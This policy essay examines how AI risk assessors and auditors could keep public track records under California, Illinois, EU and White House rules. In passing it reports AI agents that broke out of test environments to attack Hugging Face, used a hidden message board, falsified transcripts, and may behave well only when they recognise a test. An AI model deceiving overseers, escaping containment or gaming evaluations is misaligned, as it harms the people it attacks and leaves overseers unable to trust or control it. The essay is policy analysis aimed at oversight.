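When a large developer releases a new model in California, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.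 Developers can include the summaries in a system card, so those that already publish system cards need to change little.

The law therefore requires developers to publish dated judgements, but only about models that reach customers. For models used inside the company, the developer normally sends a summary of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, and the office keeps it confidential. Lawmakers had removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law would not require Anthropic to publish anything about its unreleased Model 2, and it would not have required OpenAI to publish an assessment of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

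The Legislature found that developers' reporting was inconsistent and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But each company still defines its own risk thresholds, much as credit agencies could choose how to calculate default rates before 2014. The law also requires companies to report only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a company could arguably name its evaluator and leave out the evaluator's objections.

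If evidence against a published assessment appears after the release, the developer does not have to revise the summary until it releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic wrongly told the public that it vetted everyone who used its models without biological filters, but this was probably not a violation if the company reasonably believed what it wrote. It is less clear whether a company may leave such a statement on its website after learning that it is wrong.

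California requires a company that materially changes its safety framework, which includes its risk thresholds, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers can then tell when reporting a threshold as "not crossed" has changed meaning. They still can't tell whether last year's models would have crossed the new threshold, because companies don't have to reassess those models against it.

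### Incident reports

A track record needs outcomes as well as judgements, and incident reports could supply some of those outcomes. But California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model or loss of control over one only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

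Under this definition, companies probably would not have had to report most of the 2026 break-ins. There were no known deaths or injuries, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide their actions. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board and falsified some transcripts during tests of hacking, not of deception. Anthropic would not have had to report its missing biological filters either, because they caused no known harm, although they led the company to revise a risk rating.

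The committee's analysis also describes how lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm. This spares companies from reporting every minor fault, but it also exempts many near misses that could be used to test an assessment before a disaster happens.

Even a reported incident would be hard to connect to an earlier judgement. California's form must record the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Neither state requires the form to identify the company's earlier assessment of the model or the date the company discovered the incident. To check whether the assessment had been wrong, an official would have to find it and compare it with the incident report.

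Outsiders could not do this from the official reports, which California exempts from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send lawmakers and the governor a yearly report, but the information in it will be anonymous and combined. A reader who learned that there had been three incidents in a year would not know whose assessments to check.

The 15-day deadline also starts on the day the company discovers the incident. If the early version of Opus 4.6 had caused a reportable incident in January, Anthropic could have met the deadline by reporting it in August, when its staff found the evidence. A deadline that starts at discovery is fair, since companies can't report incidents they don't know about, but it gives them no reason to search their records.

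In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. They argue that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Adding a line to the incident report form to name the assessment that covered the model would serve the same purpose and take little extra work.

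The EU's code comes closer to requiring a retrospective review. A company that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reason to believe something has materially undermined that explanation. Anthropic's discovery about its filters looks like a case for such an update. The regulator could compare the old and new reports, but the public would see at most a summary. A company could also meet the requirement by correcting the assessment without analysing why it had been wrong.

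### What the new auditors will check

An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company followed its own safety framework. If the framework requires a test for biological weapons skills, and the company runs the test but wrongly concludes that the model is harmless, the auditor could still truthfully report full compliance. An audit is better suited to catching operational failures, such as Anthropic's missing filters, than wrong conclusions about risk.

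The auditor's report must cover the company's internal controls, the audit method, conflicts of interest and any material deviations from the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The report must also explain the deviations and recommend fixes, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins.

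These published reports could become a modest record of the auditors' work. A reader could compare one year's report with the next and find faults that the first auditor had missed. But if ten developers fell under the law, several auditors would together produce only ten reports a year, and it would take many years to collect enough to compare the auditors statistically.

The White House accord has an earlier deadline and fewer published details. Each company promised to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors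 have no deadline for finishing their work. Mascellino writes that the auditors report to the board committee and does not mention a public report.

Anthropic has voluntarily gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make all the relevant evidence public, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. The published results should add to METR's public record while the arrangement lasts, but the other signatories don't have to do the same.

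Some auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments. Her critique of the accord (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*) is about who will audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Established firms have an interest in saying this because they would gain from rules that kept rivals out. The worry about undercutting is still reasonable, since S&P won back business in commercial mortgage ratings while rating more generously than its competitors.

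### Proposals to audit the auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for such a profession. They argue that publishing more documents can't create enough trust, because many important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to inspect confidential evidence and examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI. Several of the many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, so they know the work well but may also benefit from greater demand for it.

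The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They propose the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

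Two of the paper's eight recommended next steps deal with the quality of audits. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good audits and auditors are. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board's inspectors review some of an accounting firm's finished audits and judge whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They can fault an audit even if the company's accounts were accurate. An AI version could therefore start work before anything went wrong. It could have faulted the evidence behind Anthropic's February rating for automated research, as METR did, even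 though METR accepted the rating.

These inspections don't produce an accuracy rate, however. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so the share with faults doesn't show how often a firm's audits fall short overall. An audit with plenty of evidence can also be wrong, and counting those cases requires separately comparing audits with later events.

Agreement between auditors would be another measure of quality that doesn't depend on outcomes, but auditors can agree because they share a blind spot. Suppose two auditors each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²). If they use the same tests and make the same mistakes, they will agree on every question and still be right only 80% of the time. METR and Anthropic shared a blind spot in March, when neither knew about the January break-in.

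Brundage and colleagues also propose that every audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically if an important one stops being true. This would have helped readers of Anthropic's February report. If the rating for known biological weapons had listed the assumption that the filters ran for everyone except vetted users, it would have lapsed as soon as staff found the gap.

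A finding can lapse for two reasons, though. The company may have changed the system after the audit, in which case the auditor may have been right at the time. Or the assumption may have been false from the start, as it was with the filters, and the lapse exposes an error. A track record would need to separate these cases and keep the lapsed findings in the count. If an auditor makes 20 findings, eight lapse and 11 of the other 12 hold up, the auditor could advertise a 92% success rate by leaving out the lapsed ones. The true figure could be anywhere from 55% to 95%, depending on how many of the eight were right when the auditor made them.

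The researchers expect auditing to help people learn from "real-world outcomes" and improve their standards. But the paper's eight recommendations for next steps don't specifically include having auditors publish how their past conclusions compare with those outcomes. The public analysis of audit quality would be a natural place for this comparison, if its funders chose to include it.

Another proposal, AEF-1, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. An evaluator who meets them is more likely to do good work, but could still be wrong. *Audit Cards* may come closest to asking for past accuracy, but it covers only an evaluator's experience.

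## What the cases share, and what a record of AI judgements could measure

Any rule requiring AI assessors to report their past accuracy would first have to define accuracy. How hard that is depends on five things: how many judgements there are, how clear the outcome is, how soon it arrives, whether the scale stays the same, and whether the judgement itself changes what happens. (New York's figures score operations, not predictions, but a surgeon who accepts a patient has judged that the operation is worth the risk.)

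| Record | Number of judgements | Outcome | Delay | Scale | Does the judgement change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Hundreds or thousands at large agencies | Clear: a missed payment | One to ten years in the required tables | Same letters for decades | Somewhat: a downgrade can make borrowing harder |
| Heart surgery | Small for each surgeon | Very clear: a death | About 30 days | Stable measure, adjusted for risk | Strongly: the surgeon decides who has the operation |
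| Stock ratings | About 950 per firm in seven and a half years | Fairly clear: return against the market | Months | Firms can move the cutoff for "buy" | Slightly: investors may trade on the rating |
| UK budget forecasts | At least two sets a year, each with many figures | Clear, after allowing for reclassification | One to five years | Pounds and percentages | Somewhat: ministers may change policy |
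| METR's time horizons | A few dozen models | Fairly clear: a repeat test | Weeks or months | Test revised twice in 2026 | Hardly |
| Ratings of catastrophic AI risk | Five for misalignment at Anthropic in ten months | Almost impossible to observe | Unknown | Definitions changed repeatedly | Strongly: safeguards depend on the rating |

Ratings of catastrophic AI risk do worst, or close to worst, on all five points. But an assessor can learn from its record without thousands of judgements. The UK's budget forecaster publishes only a few sets of forecasts a year, but its reviews are useful because it can trace each error to a particular tax or assumption. AI risk reports also contain many smaller claims, most of them easier to check than the overall rating.

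### What twenty clean results prove

Suppose an assessor has rated 20 risks "very low" and no catastrophe has followed. Medical researchers have the same problem when they try a treatment on a few patients and nobody is harmed. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the calculation. If each case has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that brings this chance down to 5%:

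Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 judgements the limit is about 14%. If a catastrophe followed one in seven of this assessor's "very low" ratings, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 20. For Anthropic's five misalignment ratings, the limit is 45%. Almost everyone believes the danger is lower than that, but their reasons come from other evidence, because the clean record can't rule out a rate that high.

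Twenty results also can't do much to separate a good assessor from a bad one. All 20 will be clean 82% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and 36% of the time if it is 5%, which would be unacceptably high for catastrophes. A reader who first thought these two rates equally likely should be only about 70% sure of the lower one after 20 clean results.

An assessor needs about 300 independent judgements without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Anthropic has been issuing about six misalignment ratings a year, so this would take about 50 years. If "very low" means less than one in a thousand, it would take about 3,000 judgements and 500 years.

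*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version of this problem in forecasts of future models' capabilities. It says that evaluators could earn some trust by building a track record, but that no such records existed and there might not be many generations of models left before AI became dangerous. It proposes that developers instead list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. The list would also help anyone who later checks a judgement, because each assumption can turn out to be wrong independently of the others.

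### Judgements on related models

These calculations treat each judgement as a separate test, which makes the assessor's record look better than it is. Two of Anthropic's five misalignment ratings covered the same model, Opus 4.6, in the same month. Even ratings of different models often rely on the same tests, training methods and staff.

Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, calculated how much correlation between borrowers matters for credit ratings. If 300 borrowers have the same grade, none defaults, and their risks are independent, the upper limit on their default rate is 0.99%. But borrowers tend to do well or badly together, so a year without defaults may just have been a good year for the economy. When Pluto and Tasche assumed a 12% correlation between the values of the borrowers' assets, the limit rose to 2.78%, about the same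 as for 106 independent borrowers with no defaults.

The 12% was the lowest figure for companies in the international banking rules of the time. Two consecutive Claude models probably have more in common than two companies that borrow in the same year. In the extreme case, all 20 judgements depend on one assumption and would fail together, so they count as a single judgement and the upper limit is 95%.

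There is some evidence that Anthropic's reports share assumptions. The February and August reports both used experience with earlier models as part of their case. If those models had a serious problem that nobody noticed, both arguments would be weaker.

The same difficulty arises within a single report. In August, Anthropic claimed that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment affecting all their behaviour. It supported this with four sub-claims, none stronger than "unlikely", about earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and the results of alignment tests. Four moderately good reasons can together make a strong case if they are largely independent. But if models can recognise tests and behave well during them, the alignment results and some of the experience with earlier models both become less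 reassuring.

Pluto and Tasche also found a way to get more out of scarce data. They assume that the agency has ranked its grades correctly, so that A is no riskier than B and B is no riskier than C. Results for the lower grades can then help set an upper limit on A's default rate. In their example, 100 A borrowers without a default would give a limit of about 3%, but adding 700 B and C borrowers, also without a default, lowers it to 0.37%.

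An AI assessor could do the same. If it had 20 clean "very low" ratings and 40 clean "low" ones, the limit for "very low" would fall from 14% to about 5%. But this assumes that "very low" risks are no worse than "low" ones, which is one of the things a track record is supposed to check.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A correct warning can look false because people acted on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see the alert and give fluids and steroids, and the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop. When someone later compares the predictions with what happened, the program seems to have exaggerated the risk, and it seems less accurate the better the treatment works.

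The same thing could happen to an AI assessor. Suppose it correctly gives each of ten models a 30% chance of enabling serious misuse within a year if released without extra safeguards. The developers then add safeguards that cut each model's chance to 3%, which leaves a 74% chance that none of them enables serious misuse. If none does, and a scorer ignores the safeguards, the assessor's Brier score is 0.09. A rival who missed the danger and gave every unprotected model a 3% chance would score 0.0009, a hundred times better.

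Reassuring judgements have the opposite problem. A "low" rating may lead a company to relax its safeguards, which makes the rating less accurate than when the assessor wrote it. It may also lead people to stop looking for problems, so that the rating seems correct whether or not it is.

In some cases no simple forecast can be right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid surge is above 50%. If distancing always prevents a surge and a surge always comes without it, then a surge comes only when its forecast chance is 50% or lower.

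They can avoid this problem by forecasting separately for each response. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whether or not officials impose distancing. The AI assessor could likewise write "30% without the safeguards, 3% with them". But events will test only one of the two numbers.

This leaves room for manipulation. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward honest answers here, even when the forecaster gives a number for each possible response. For example, the assessor can expect a better Brier score if the developer adds the safeguards, because a 3% risk is easier to predict than a 30% one. The assessor could encourage the developer to add them by overstating the risk without safeguards as 60%. If the developer did so, that figure would never be scored, because the outcome without safeguards would never be observed.

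Balcarcel and colleagues would prefer trials in which randomly chosen hospitals or wards use a prediction program, so that researchers can compare patients' health with and without it. But they acknowledge that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the program may be out of date. AI developers can more easily run the same model with and without its safeguards in a closed test. This can show whether the warning about the model's abilities was right and whether the safeguards work, but not how many people would have tried to misuse the model without safeguards.

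A track record should therefore include what the developer did in response to each warning, and when. Balcarcel and colleagues similarly argue that if doctors usually follow a program's advice, its apparent inaccuracy may be a sign of success.

### Substitutes for a catastrophe

Developers of self-driving cars also have to make safety decisions before they have enough accidents to count. If a type of failure happens once every 100 million miles, a developer who has driven 10 million test miles has a 90% chance of never having seen it. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that developers can responsibly release a car they expect to be safe, provided they keep collecting evidence and act on near misses without waiting for deaths. This approach works best when near misses are much more common than crashes.

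AI assessors can use several kinds of lesser event. One is the discovery that a safeguard was broken or missing. For example, the absence of the biological filters that The Next Web reported on disproved a specific statement about who was using the models without them. Such a discovery can't show that harm would have followed, and it depends on somebody looking. A safeguard that nobody has attacked will have a perfect record, so the entry should include how much effort went into trying to break it.

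Someone may also find that a model has an ability the assessor said it lacked. If they used the same version of the model, this is about as clear as AI outcomes get, but the judgement still depends on how the original claim was worded. Suppose a model fails a test in January and passes it in December with much better software around it. The claim that the model couldn't do the task was wrong, but it would have been correct if limited to the tools available in January. The discovery may also show which assumption failed. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators often test a simpler task in place of the dangerous one, assuming that a model that fails the first would fail the second too. That assumption was wrong if the model fails the simpler task but later manages the dangerous one by another route.

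A later judgement that a model had crossed a threshold is weaker evidence, because it is another opinion. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but this didn't prove Anthropic wrong. The record could list the claim as disputed and give both positions. If the company later concedes, the case against its original judgement is much stronger, and the record will show how long it took to concede.

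A revised rating should count as an error only if it corrects an earlier mistake. Anthropic corrected its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons because it had been wrong about its own safeguards at the time. Its higher misalignment rating in August followed the cybersecurity incidents but also covered newer models, so that change is partly a correction and partly an update. Simply counting corrections would favour assessors who never admit errors, so it would be fairer to measure how long an assessor takes to revise a rating after the evidence appears.

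Incidents depend least on the assessor's own opinion, though someone still has to interpret them. A count of incidents also needs the total it was drawn from. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, a far lower rate than six among 600. A model that behaves recklessly in a hacking exercise may also behave differently in ordinary use.

These events are common enough to distinguish between assessors, although nobody can convert them into a probability of catastrophe without knowing how often a broken filter or a reckless test run would lead to one. If an assessor's supporting claims fail 30% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance of 20 claims in a row without a failure is less than 0.1%. An assessor whose supporting claims keep failing deserves less trust when it concludes that a risk is "low", even if no catastrophe has happened.

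### How UL 4600 tracks a safety case

UL 4600, a safety standard for products that operate without human supervision, gives the self-driving industry a standard method for checking a safety case one claim at a time. Its third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Engineers are still working out how best to apply the standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026), for example, combines it with a newer international standard.

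UL 4600 requires "safety performance indicators". *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines one as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. For example, a camera's 1% miss rate for pedestrians is a measurement, and it becomes an indicator when the safety case claims that the car is safe because the camera misses no more than, say, 2%. If the measured rate goes above 2%, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument.

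A single incident does not always cross the threshold. If the safety case allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, one such incident may be the one the developer expected. The developer has to look at the whole fleet to tell whether they are happening too often.

The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as a backup system switching on more often than planned. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also recommends comparing the losses predicted from leading indicators with actual losses, so that developers can see whether their early warnings are reliable. AI developers can't do this for catastrophes, but they could do it for less serious events, for example by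 checking whether weaknesses in a filter predict real attempts to misuse a model.

Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its indicator still looks fine, because the indicator catches only some of the ways the claim can fail. A large safety case also has too many claims for each to have an indicator. They therefore propose indicators that check the other indicators. One of these would trigger whenever a loss occurred without any warning from the lower-level measurements. The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 would have triggered this indicator, but only in August, when Anthropic discovered the break-in.

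Anthropic's August report is already in a suitable form, with numbered claims and sub-claims. Somebody would have to add the measurements and thresholds.

### One claim from statement to result

For example, a hypothetical company that tests its models' hacking skills might say in its safety case that "our test environment is isolated from the internet". The 2026 incidents showed why isolation matters, but the statement has no date and doesn't specify which tests it covers. The company could rewrite it as "from January to March 2027, no test environment will have a working internet connection just before a hacking test of Model X is due to start".

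Next it chooses an indicator. Just before each test, a small program tries to contact an outside server that the company controls. The measurement is the number of attempts that get through, and the threshold is zero. The company publishes the claim, the method and the threshold on January 4, before any results come in. In April it publishes this entry:

> **Claim 14 is false.** Of 40,000 checks, 12 reached the outside server. All 12 were at one partner, whose settings were wrong from February 2 to February 9. We cancelled the 12 tests before they began and found no contact between Model X and outside systems. We have suspended testing at this partner and are reviewing claim 3, which relies on claim 14.

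This is far more informative than a year without a catastrophe. It gives the number of checks, which shows that the failure was rare, and the cause, which shows that the 12 failures were really one mistake. It also shows why the company had to set the threshold in advance. If it had allowed one open connection per 1,000 tests, the limit would have been 40 and the same results would have counted as a success.

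The company's overall risk rating could still be right despite the failure. A good safety case has several layers of protection, and here one layer caught a fault in another. Claim 3 might still hold after the review. The record should include the outcome, because otherwise the company could report dozens of small failures without ever reconsidering its main conclusion.

The check detects a connection that someone left open, but it could miss one that a capable model makes for itself, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. All 40,000 checks could come back clean even if the tests were not isolated. The company therefore also needs a lagging indicator, such as a count of outside systems that appear in its network logs. If the logs show contact after a clean check, the company will know that the check is inadequate.

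Finally, the company could improve its score by writing many easy claims. If it published 95 that were almost certain to be true and five that mattered, and all five failed, it could still advertise a 95% success rate. Readers would need to see which claims the overall rating depends on, and which of those have no indicator.

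## The arguments for and against making publication compulsory

The case for a legal duty to publish rests on four claims. People who rely on AI risk assessments can't tell good assessors from bad ones. A complete track record would help them do so. Assessors would make better judgements if their record were public. And as long as publication is voluntary, assessors will publish only the flattering parts. Much of the evidence on these claims comes from finance and medicine, so applying it to AI involves some guesswork.

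### Testing the case for a duty

Readers can already judge an assessor to some extent without a published track record. They can study the assessor's methods and decide whether the conclusion follows, as METR did with Anthropic's reports, and the field is small enough for specialists to know who does careful work. But much of the evidence is confidential, and Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The White House accord and the Illinois law are also likely to bring in new auditors, so a company's board may have to choose among auditors it has never heard of.

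It is less certain that a record would help. Ratings of catastrophic risk are too few to compare assessors on, and even if their smaller claims are compared instead, readers need some way to act on what they learn. The developer usually picks the evaluator, so a member of the public who learns that an evaluator is often wrong can't hire a different one. Regulators, insurers and large customers have more influence. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include auditing in their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. A defence ministry could go further and accept only auditors with a complete record.

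The weakest argument for compulsory publication is that it would make assessors better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies have stronger incentives to follow best practice if their risk assessments are public and verified, because others would notice any deviation. But a company can follow every recommended practice and still misjudge a risk. After the Dodd-Frank reforms, rating agencies issued more false warnings, and their ratings did not become more accurate. The encouraging cases are the UK's budget forecaster, which corrected specific faults in its models, and Anthropic, whose staff found the January break-in while gathering material for METR. Both organisations learned by searching their own records, and the loss of customers played no part. A duty to publish is therefore more likely to improve assessors' judgment if it makes them review their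 past work than if it only embarrasses them.

Economists' standard reply to the worry about selective disclosure is that no law is needed, because readers can infer a poor record from silence. Suppose the judgements of four evaluators hold up 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. If none of them publishes, readers assume the average, 75%, for each, so the best evaluator gains by publishing. Readers then assume 70% for the other three, so the evaluator at 80% publishes too. The evaluator at 70% then publishes for the same reason, and readers can infer that the one still silent has the worst record.

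Voluntary publication only works if readers notice when an assessor publishes nothing and can check that a published record is complete. With AI they usually can't, because an evaluator that left out three failures would look the same as one that had none. The available examples point both ways. Anthropic volunteered an embarrassing correction about its biological filters. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays an allegation from WIRED that OpenAI became "more guarded" about publishing its economists' negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. That allegation isn't about risk assessments, so it is only indirect evidence. Even a scrupulous company chooses which of its mistakes to revisit, and probably the best argument for a legal duty is that it could require the company to include them all.

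### Ways to protect a score

An assessor who expects to be scored can avoid being proved wrong by making vague judgements. For example, it could write "We do not have significant concerns about X", which is hard to prove false, instead of "This model cannot complete task X with the tools available in January". If an assessor makes 40 judgements, only ten are specific enough to check, and nine of those hold up, it could advertise a 90% success rate. A law could require it to report the other 30 as well, and to say in advance what evidence would count against each important judgement.

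Some evaluators already want to work this way. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is trying this at OpenAI. It is one of four organisations in a programme that has outside staff work inside the company, which OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). One claim Apollo will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single documented attempt would refute. Another is that "strong evaluations" don't elicit subversion, though people could disagree about which evaluations count as strong.

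The AAIMES Network, a group of government AI institutes, warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that overly rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming. Even with a fixed format, an evaluator could pad its record with easy claims, so someone who understands the assessment would have to check that the claims that can be scored include the ones its conclusion depends on.

Assessors may also exaggerate risks so that nobody can accuse them of missing one, an objection borrowed from credit ratings. It applies more to outside evaluators, which lose little from a false alarm, than to laboratories, which lose money if a high risk rating delays a product. Penalizing overestimates as well as underestimates would help somewhat. An evaluator that believes a risk is 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 if it reports 5% and a worse score of 0.07 if it reports 20%. But that penalty is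 tiny compared with the damage to an evaluator that reported 5% before a disaster.

Stating the honest probability and acting even when it is small is a better way to be cautious than exaggerating, though some readers might welcome the exaggeration because missing a catastrophe is far worse than delaying a product. If the evaluator privately triples its estimate to be safe and a regulator then triples it again, a 2% risk becomes 18%, and nobody can tell how much of that figure is based on evidence.

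The third way to protect a score is to refuse difficult work, as some heart surgeons did. Laboratories can rarely do this where the law makes them assess each new model, but an outside evaluator can decline. An evaluator worried about its score would avoid an assignment like Apollo's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

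A fair record would list inconclusive assessments separately from errors and give the reason for each. Transluce, a non-profit in the same programme, promises something close to this in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says it will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors hold it against a company when it refuses access without a good reason. Some refusals by assessors are also useful, since a developer that can't find anyone to accept its terms may have to offer better ones.

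### Evaluators with no record yet

Compulsory publication could put new evaluators at a disadvantage, because they have no past judgements to publish and a cautious client may prefer an established evaluator. Newcomers to credit rating have faced this problem for decades. It matters for AI because Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, partly so that one auditor's failure doesn't undermine the whole system. However, without published records a cautious client would probably pick the most famous evaluator anyway, so it's unclear that a duty to publish would make things worse for newcomers.

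Records could cover individuals as well as organisations. Brundage and colleagues report that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings, and they think signatures may suit AI audits too. If an experienced auditor founded a new firm, clients could look up the assessments that person had signed. They also propose accreditation in tiers, which might let a new firm start with less demanding work. The cost of compliance is a more serious barrier. A small non-profit can easily file its judgements in an archive, but it might struggle to pay for a detailed review of each one.

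### Dangerous details and lawsuits

Some evidence shouldn't be public. The AAIMES Network recommends transparency by default, but wants evaluators to withhold dangerous data, methods for defeating safeguards, and test questions that developers might use to train later models. It distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. A track record could follow the same division, so the public might read that a claim about a filter had proved false on March 3, while the regulator and the developer also saw the attack that defeated the filter.

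An assessor can also prove that it made a confidential judgement without revealing it. It publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the document that would change if anyone altered a word. When the assessor later releases the document, readers can recalculate the code to confirm that the text is the original. However, a company could file one document that rates a risk "high" and another that rates it "low", then release whichever proved right. To prevent this, the archive would have to count every code and require the company to release or explain the document behind each one.

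A duty to publish that applied only to evaluators would conflict with existing contracts. Transluce's contract lets OpenAI ask for non-public information to be removed from the report, and bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A law ordering Transluce to publish everything would force it to break its contract or turn down the work. The law would have to bind OpenAI too, for example by cancelling such clauses or making the company disclose that a withheld judgement exists.

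If a company admits in a retrospective review that it rated a risk too low, someone who was harmed could also quote the admission in court as proof of negligence. The company's lawyers would have good reason to make the review as bland as possible. Rating agencies reacted similarly to new liability by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing, if auditors follow best practice. A legislature could extend this idea to retrospective reviews. Courts might refuse to accept an admission made in a review as evidence but still allow the underlying logs and emails. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because a company could escape responsibility for anything by admitting it in a yearly review.

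### Candour and the OpenAI dismissals

A duty to publish may also make staff less frank, because if they know the public will read their doubts, they may raise them only in conversation or not at all. A law could reduce this risk by covering only formally issued judgements and leaving drafts confidential. The drawback is that assessors can be more honest in drafts. For example, Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was more informative than its public one.

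Outside evaluators also depend on employees who speak frankly. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, after some of them had worked with METR. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

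OpenAI says an internal investigation found the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not publicly describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR.

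The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason verbally as "the way I communicated with METR", and adds, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her permission to do so for recruiting and she had asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

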